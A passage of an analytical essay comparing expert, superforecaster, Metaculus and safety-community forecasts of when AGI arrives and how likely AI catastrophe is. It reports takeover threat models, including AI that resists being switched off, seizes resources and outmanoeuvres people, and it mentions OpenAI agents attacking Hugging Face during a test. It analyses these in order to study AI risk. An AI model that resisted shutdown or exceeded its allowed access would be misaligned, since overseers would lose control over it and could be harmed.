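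The panel's date is later than both recent ESPAI dates for HLMI, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the late-2024 round, even though HLMI must also manage physical tasks and be cheaper than a person. At least some of the difference may come from the question, because HLMI only has to be feasible, whereas LEAP asks about a product on the market that a majority of panellists recognise as AGI, and recognition could lag behind the event by years. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to LEAP questions that ask what panellists will say instead of how likely something is. The AGI question has this form. The critique also mentions, in defence of such questions, that people sometimes answer more honestly about others' opinions than about their own. Even so, the panel's date is better treated as an upper limit on when its members expect the technology itself.

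Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. They also found that individual panellists' uncertainty and disagreement between panellists each account for about half of the variation in the forecasts. The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 is consistent with that uncertainty and disagreement. These forecasters expect AGI later than many risk advocates do, but they aren't sure it will come late.

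Superforecasters have also come to expect larger effects from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. Panellists were also asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. It would be out of date to describe superforecasters as the group that doubts AI will progress quickly.

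### Catastrophe in the 2026 panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. The overall medians come from Insider.gr, which takes them from Bloomberg.

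| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the experts estimate the risk at 5% overall, 10% if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Some accounts of these results correctly describe rapid progress as doubling the risk, relative to the overall estimate, and others correctly describe it as multiplying the risk by five, relative to slow progress.

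The LEAP experts' 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament. The tournament's figure came from about 30 people, while LEAP draws on a much wider range of specialists, including many economists and policy researchers. The lower figure therefore probably doesn't mean that specialists have become less worried since 2022.

The superforecasters' risk estimate for 2100 has barely changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%. This is more surprising, because superforecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters asked in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, on a definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus. By the same arithmetic as before, the superforecasters on LEAP now give roughly 40% by 2047, on a definition that is harder to meet in most respects. If superforecasters' risk estimates had depended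 mainly on dates, they should have risen noticeably. The two groups have different members, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that superforecasters now think powerful AI is less dangerous once it exists than they did in 2022.

Their view of smaller disasters may help to explain this. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters therefore thought serious accidents more likely than experts did, even though they gave lower odds of a catastrophe on the scale of a world war or worse. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release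 of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Expecting many accidents but few catastrophes makes sense if early disasters lead to effective rules, but not if the first serious failure is too large to recover from or the rules lag behind the technology. Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. Another sceptical argument is about who would be responsible. One participant wrote that the most plausible routes to deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. That may be right, but the distinction is not very reassuring if an AI system could help someone make a pathogen that kills a billion people.

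### Much earlier dates on Metaculus

Not all forecasters expect AGI to come late. Metaculus publishes the combined forecasts of anyone who chooses to take part. On 26 July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with well over a thousand forecasters.

Metaculus defines weakly general AI as a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, answer 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from a limited amount of play. For its harder question, a system must hold a two-hour conversation in which judges can't tell it from a human, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on knowledge and programming tests.

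Neither definition is about employment. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that the robotics requirement could delay the harder date even if AI can already do most remote jobs. It adds that a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do those jobs, because the definition doesn't require working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas. The Metaculus date of 2032 is therefore earlier than LEAP's 2050s partly because it is for passing a list of tests, while LEAP's is for outperforming nearly all professionals.

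The crowd also matters, because people who forecast AI on Metaculus in their free time tend to be unusually interested in it. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasters' expected wait on questions of this kind has fallen from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even where the definition includes robotics. Expert surveys have moved in the same direction, but a forecast that can move by decades is not a reason to be confident in 2032 as a date.

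### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, but that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will not lead to it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he instead proposes a system that learns how the world works largely by observing it, predicts the results of its possible actions, and plans accordingly. He thinks text contains too little of what a young child learns about objects, space, and cause and effect by looking around and touching things.

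He has also argued mathematically that language models would almost always fail at long tasks. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 pieces and less than 1% after 5,000.

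LeCun's algebra is correct, but his assumptions look wrong for current systems, which can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. When LEAP's April 2026 survey opened, the best measured system could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had added a newer model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That would be very hard if errors compounded the way LeCun describes. This evidence is weaker against his argument about the physical world, because you can test a program by running it, which isn't possible for much of life. But that argument casts more doubt on HLMI, which covers all tasks, than on LEAP's AGI, which excludes physical work.

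LeCun's doubts about language models don't by themselves justify his estimate of a less than 0.01% chance of catastrophe, because if another design works, it could be dangerous too. He also needs the argument that he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that humans want to dominate one another because we evolved as a social species, and that intelligence doesn't require this drive. In their view, engineers would have to build it into a machine and have no reason to.

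The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without desiring it, because power is useful for nearly every other goal. A system whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it is done. LeCun answers that engineers can build in objectives and limits that prevent this, and improve them with experience, as they did with aircraft. He may well be right, but it's hard to see how anyone could be more than 99.99% sure of that before the machines exist. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction alone is at least 38 times LeCun's figure.

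Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agrees with much of LeCun's view of the technology but not with his view of the danger. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ from their training data, and that they need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols, as ordinary computer programs do. Progress since then counts against the title's literal claim. Marcus can point out that many of the best systems now run code and use other conventional software, a version of the combination he recommended. If so, he was right about what neural networks needed but too pessimistic about how soon companies would add it.

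Marcus nonetheless signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In his essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published the same year, he argued that unreliable systems can do great harm in the hands of criminals or careless companies, whether or not superintelligence is near. Classing him only as a sceptic would therefore give a misleading picture of what he wants governments to do.

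### Whether anyone should give a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. They don't claim that it is tiny. There are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and no similar enough events, from which to estimate the risk as an insurer does with car crashes. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the laws of physics that astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that expressing it as a percentage makes it evidence.

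They think this matters because governments can force people to comply. A state that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they could be expected to accept, and a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason. This objection applies equally to LeCun's 0.01% and to a risk advocate's 95%. The tournament results support it, since people who had discussed the same questions for months still gave answers that differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

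Karger defends the numbers by arguing that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. People who organise hearings and workshops about AI already assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, without saying how large. Published estimates at least give people something to disagree with. He compares them with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have tracked for decades. Inflation forecasters, however, find out within a year or two how wrong they were.

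It's hard to decide on a safety rule without implicitly guessing the probability of disaster. Suppose a rule would cost 1 unit and halve the probability of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth its cost if the probability *p* satisfies *p* × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1, which means *p* is above 0.2%. A government that considers only these costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if its ministers say that no number is warranted.

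But this doesn't show that the government has any good way of telling whether the risk is above 0.2%. The calculation also breaks down if, as some people do, we treat extinction as a practically unlimited loss, because almost any probability would then justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This approach works well for cheap measures such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, which would be useful even if AI never became very powerful. It helps less with expensive measures, such as a halt to the most advanced training, which are worth their cost on some estimates and not on others.

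Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should plan for AI scenarios as they plan for wars, by preparing for any that are plausible and serious enough without first agreeing on their probability. They add that a 20% forecast is of little use to a decision-maker unless it comes with information about which actions would change that probability. Both points are useful, but calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgement of probability. For example, a planner who prepares for an AI takeover but not an alien invasion has guessed how likely each one is.

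In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, even if the methods improve quickly, because organisations, laws and safety requirements change slowly. That would leave time to find problems and to keep people in control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

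Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and someone is legally responsible. It is weaker inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready and have strong reasons to do so. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before slow adoption could have restrained them. The response, however, partly fits the idea of a normal technology. OpenAI and METR investigated and published what had gone wrong, and Insider.gr reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was open to slowing development.

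## When risk advocates expect human-level AI

LeCun expects human-level AI to need new methods and thinks the danger is negligible. Many people who are alarmed about AI expect human-level AI soon, but some of the best-known risk advocates decline to give a date, and one of them criticised AI researchers for being too sure of their dates.

### Bostrom's objection to his own poll

In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the risk to a wide audience, Bostrom writes that these figures "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". The respondents left a 10% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100.

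He objects to the late end of the range. He gives no 50% date of his own and doesn't say that 2040 is wrong, although putting more probability on late dates usually makes the 50% date later too. For example, if he raised the chance of arrival after 2075 from 10% to 25% and scaled down the earlier probabilities in proportion, the chance by 2040 would fall from 50% to about 42%, and the 50% date would move to around 2049.

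Bostrom's reason is that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. They have sometimes overestimated how hard a task was, as with chess, which fairly simple programs turned out to play well. More often, he argues, they underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overestimated their favourite technique. Like the sceptical superforecasters, he had noticed that the expected date for human-level machines kept receding, by his account about a year every year. Müller and Bostrom had also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so his doubts were about how hard the problem itself might be, not about a war or a collapse.

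Compared with his respondents, he gave a higher probability to superintelligence soon after human-level AI, and he thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes somewhat more likely than balanced ones. So he could be very worried without expecting human-level AI soon. In a passage quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb and adds, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur."

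Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, had reached a similar view. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises him as saying that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will take less than thirty years, or that it will take more than a hundred.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on timing

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is a reply to people who wanted to leave the problem until AGI was closer. He starts with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where students are filling in a questionnaire. A student who is alone responds 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignore the smoke responds only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the second student is afraid of looking foolish. He points out that visible smoke is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, yet people leave when the alarm rings because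 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will be embarrassed. He expects no event to remove the fear of embarrassment about AGI, because people will always be able to argue about the signs.

Yudkowsky also thinks that experts can be very close to a technology without knowing it. He writes that important developments often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", a line quoted in a MetaFilter discussion of the essay. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. If Yudkowsky is right, an expert's feeling that AGI is distant is poor evidence that it is. This doesn't mean AGI is near, and he doesn't claim that it does.

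One MetaFilter reader answered that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Bostrom described the same pattern. Yudkowsky also chose his examples with hindsight, and he doesn't count the technologies that seemed decades away and were. Together, the technologies that came sooner than expected and the failed predictions about AI are a reason to keep a wide range of dates.

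In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separate "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls", and they treat timing as a hard one. A doctor can likewise be sure that rabies will kill a patient who already has symptoms, but not know on which day. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster because they think nobody knows how to give a superhuman system the aims its makers intend, but the date depends on how many new ideas are still missing, how quickly companies can add computing power, and whether governments step in.

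The two predictions aren't fully independent, though, because the book's claim assumes something like present methods. If superhuman AI took another sixty years, the methods might be quite different, and researchers would have much longer to work on controlling it. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster whatever the date must also think the extra decades would do little to reduce the risk.

A person can favour acting now without expecting AGI soon. Suppose preparing properly would take twenty years, and she thinks AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within that time and an unprepared world would have a 40% chance of catastrophe. Waiting would then leave a 6% risk (0.15 × 0.4) from early arrival alone, even if she gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2080.

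### Safety leaders and the year 2033

Advocates who give dates tend to give early ones. In the February 2026 poll of 59 safety leaders, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Nearly three quarters of the leaders thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2035, but only 22% thought it was that likely by 2030.

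The ESPAI researchers' date for HLMI, from December 2024, was 2042, nine years after the leaders' date for AGI. But AI Impacts asks about every task, while the leaders' AGI only has to cover more than 90% of job roles. The researchers' date for full automation of labour, which also concerns whole jobs, was 2098, 65 years after the leaders' date. Neither comparison is fair, because the hardest tenth of jobs could account for much of the difference, and we can't say how much without researchers' answers to the 90% question.

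The answers are also 14 months apart. The researchers' date for HLMI had once moved thirteen years earlier over a similar period, so by February 2026 they might have agreed with the leaders. But not everyone's dates were getting earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about three years later between January 2025 and January 2026. The leaders' 2033 is also the median of their individual 50% dates, whereas 2042 comes from an average of fitted curves. The leaders may well expect powerful AI sooner than typical researchers do, but these figures can't show how much sooner.

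People in the poll who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The correlation was −0.25, which squared is about 0.06, so differences in dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation may be weak partly because the dates varied so little. The risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and most of that disagreement must have come from something other than timing.

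### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

The leaders' 50% dates for AGI are close together, with the middle half spanning only five years, but this doesn't mean they know roughly when AGI will arrive. If all 59 had given AGI a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2150, their 50% dates would be identical, yet each leader would be unsure of the date by more than a century.

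Statisticians can split the total uncertainty in a group of forecasts into two parts. If *T* is the arrival date, and we pick a forecaster *i* at random and then a date from her probability distribution, the variance of *T* is

Var(*T*) = average of Var(*T* | *i*) + variance of E(*T* | *i*).

The first part is each person's own uncertainty, averaged over the group, and the second is how far apart their average dates are. Suppose the standard deviation were 20 years for each leader's own distribution and 4 years for the leaders' average dates. The total variance would be 400 + 16 = 416. Disagreement between leaders would make up only 4% of that, so someone who saw only the spread of the averages would miss nearly all the uncertainty.

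Of the 59 leaders polled, 48 also gave the year by which they thought AGI was 25% likely. The median was 2030, three years before the median 50% date, which is slight evidence that individual leaders concentrate the earlier half of their probability in a fairly short period. The organisers didn't ask for a 75% or 90% date, so the published answers can't show how much probability the leaders put on AGI taking much longer.

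### Kokotajlo and Lifland's long tails

Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland publish their whole distributions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Both were therefore far less sure of the date than the close agreement among the safety leaders might suggest.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as a confident prediction. The median is often later than the mode when a distribution rises quickly and then falls slowly. A forecaster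 might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 85% likely that AGI will arrive in some other year or never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticises The Guardian and other newspapers for comparing the old mode with a new median, which overstated how far the forecasts had moved. It also lists both men's median forecasts for AGI over the years, defining AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition sets a high standard of quality but leaves out physical work, so it matches neither HLMI nor the safety leaders' definition.

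| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The figures for 2018 and early 2020 are rough reconstructions from other probabilities that Kokotajlo gave at the time. Still, his median seems to have moved by about forty years between 2018 and 2021, and Lifland's by nearly thirty between 2021 and 2025. Both medians then moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones again in 2026. Given these shifts, either of them would struggle to defend a narrow range.

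The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April to METR's measurements, which showed that the length of software tasks AI can complete was growing faster than the two men had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

By August they had a simpler way to estimate when AI will be able to take over coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They start from the factor *u* by which AI already speeds up those engineers, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

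*d* × log₂[(*u* at automation − 1) / (*u* now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 at automation. Going from 2 to 20 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which puts automation about 21 months later, in spring 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, automation takes nearly nine doublings and arrives in spring 2030.

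Even a very low estimate of today's speed-up therefore makes the forecast date for the automated coder only two years later. The long tails must come mostly from other sources, including doubts about whether the trend will continue and whether the model is right. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, cut the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% because the higher figure felt overconfident to him.

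Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because extrapolating from task lengths, speed-ups and company revenue gave similar dates. That is only modest support, since the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to slow development should therefore predict later dates.

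### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

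The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker near the low end. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors.

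The November forecast is narrower at the early end than the January one, but even its most bullish figure, 65%, leaves about a one in three chance that AI will not be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasts like these are far too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable detail, while the November update relies most on METR's report about Anthropic. Both could be right about what they measured, since AI might double the pace of research by doing many short tasks quickly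 while still failing at long, messy ones. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to manage the long ones too, so faster research doesn't by itself show that such an AI is close.

Some people who are very worried about AI think others who share their worry expect human-level AI too soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier judged Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about 6% likely. In the same post, he said society was "massively underpreparing" for such systems. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically lose control of its future during 2027, though he considers this unlikely. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or would fail if the crucial events came later.

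## How likely risk advocates think catastrophe is

People who expect human-level AI soon can still disagree about what will happen next. Advocates' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about 10% to near certainty, partly because they are estimating different events.

### Two polls of the safety community

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, two university centres and his own institute. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and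 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

A "drastically less valuable" future is a much broader outcome than extinction. One respondent complained that the phrase could mean either the end of the world or a very good future that could have been even better, and gave an answer somewhere between the two. Another put both probabilities at about 2%, and a third put them at 98% and 96%.

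Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the probability of a claim close to his first question above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 who replied did. The other eight gave probabilities no higher than the median AI researcher's in late 2024, but they were considering only failures that more safety research could have prevented.

The 59 safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, including nine people (15%) who gave 70% or more.

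In this question, the organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, without mentioning AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others presumably had AI in mind, but 25% is an upper limit on the group's median for AI alone. People could also use AI to disempower others. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort to go into scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent dictatorship, while on average the leaders leaned slightly towards less effort on AI that takes over by itself. Some unknown part of the 25% therefore reflects fear of what people might do, rather than of AI acting on its own.

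### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to International Business Times Australia, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of 2030.

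Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right, and gave his own figure of more than 10% within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes his admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Their claims differ, however. Coxon said "could" without giving a probability, and his deadline was only about four years away. Someone who expected most of the danger to come after 2030 could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by the end of the decade very unlikely.

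Other staff spoke in general terms. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will permanently lose control of it, and that "most people could die" as a result. He gave no number. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow the automation of AI development, but signing it did not require a particular estimate of the risk.

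Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times mentions a related suspicion, that large companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep smaller competitors out. Neither motive explains much about Coxon, who had just quit and was attacking his former employers. Telling investors that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would also be an unusual way to advertise. Even if these people are sincere, their estimates of the odds could be wrong.

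### The estimates side by side

Several other advocates have given estimates, including Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute after working on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, and Christiano published a detailed set of probabilities in 2023.

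| Person | Probability | Event | Time limit | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certain, no figure | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | 2025 |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | None | None | October 2026 |
| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI arrives | Powerful AI arrives | 2023 |
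| Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | None | 2026 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 2025 |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | September 2026 |
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | September 2026 |
| Ord | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None | 2020 |

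Lists of p(doom) values usually leave out what each estimate covers, which can be badly misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, just below Holden Karnofsky at 50%. But Christiano's 46% covers every way humanity might permanently spoil its prospects during a period of very rapid change, including bad decisions by people who are still in charge. In the same set of estimates, he put the chance of AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%.

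*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the estimate of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for deep learning, at 20%, while another widely copied list puts it at 50%. He is clearly alarmed, and has compared the current path to playing Russian roulette with humanity, but his public statements don't show which figure is right. Dario Amodei's estimate appears both as 25% and, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Things could go "really, really badly" without humanity going extinct.

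Hinton has given more than one estimate. In August 2026 he told CNN 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who produces such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". He has also said that his own impression is above 50%, and that he gets to 10% to 20% by taking account of other people's views. His own impression alone would put him next to Irving.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that in some circles it is not extreme to put the chance of AI killing everyone within five years at 30%. None of the advocates in the table has put the chance of extinction that high over such a short period.

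### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky once expected advanced AI to be friendly, according to the Los Angeles Times. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that, given how engineers make AI systems, a superhuman one would kill everybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that AI that matches people would probably not stop there, because a machine can run faster than a brain, copy itself and work on improving its own design. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) disputes this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but says that this is very far from self-sustaining progress, just as chemists can make many of the components of a cell but still can't assemble a living one. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that the pieces will fit together. But Yudkowsky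 and Soares's argument doesn't require AI to improve without human help. Thousands of engineers working with steadily better AI could also build a superhuman system, though more slowly.

Engineers grow these systems rather than design them in the ordinary sense. They write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well. Nobody chooses what each number does or can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

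Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will make it behave as though it wants things. Gowers doubted this in a long conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, arguing mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. The usual reply to his main argument, which critics also make to LeCun, is that a machine can pursue a goal without desiring it, as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

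Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's aims would probably differ from those its makers intended, because many different aims lead to the same good behaviour in training. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and so left us with a taste for sweetness. We now satisfy that taste with sweeteners such as sucralose, which contain almost no energy and would have been hard to predict from the process that produced the taste. According to the summary in International Business Times Australia, they also think that goals specified in training won't remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

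An AI with strange aims could probably get more of whatever it wanted by using the energy and materials people depend on, even though it would have no particular reason to hate them. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether it might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, and conclude that in each case something else would serve its purposes better. They think humans would lose the resulting conflict, much as a weak chess player loses to a grandmaster, although no one can predict which moves will decide the game.

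Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty also depends on their claim that people won't be able to learn from their mistakes. Engineers could study the failures of early aircraft and reactors. With superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that can. They compare the problem to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair, and add that nobody yet understands how the probe works.

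This last step seems to me to be where near certainty is won or lost.

The odds of surviving superhuman AI are terrible if good behaviour in weaker systems is almost no evidence of how stronger ones will behave, but they may be quite good if it usually carries over. Anyone who sees at least a one in five chance that it usually carries over, and thinks humanity would survive if it did, can't put the risk from building superhuman AI above 80%.

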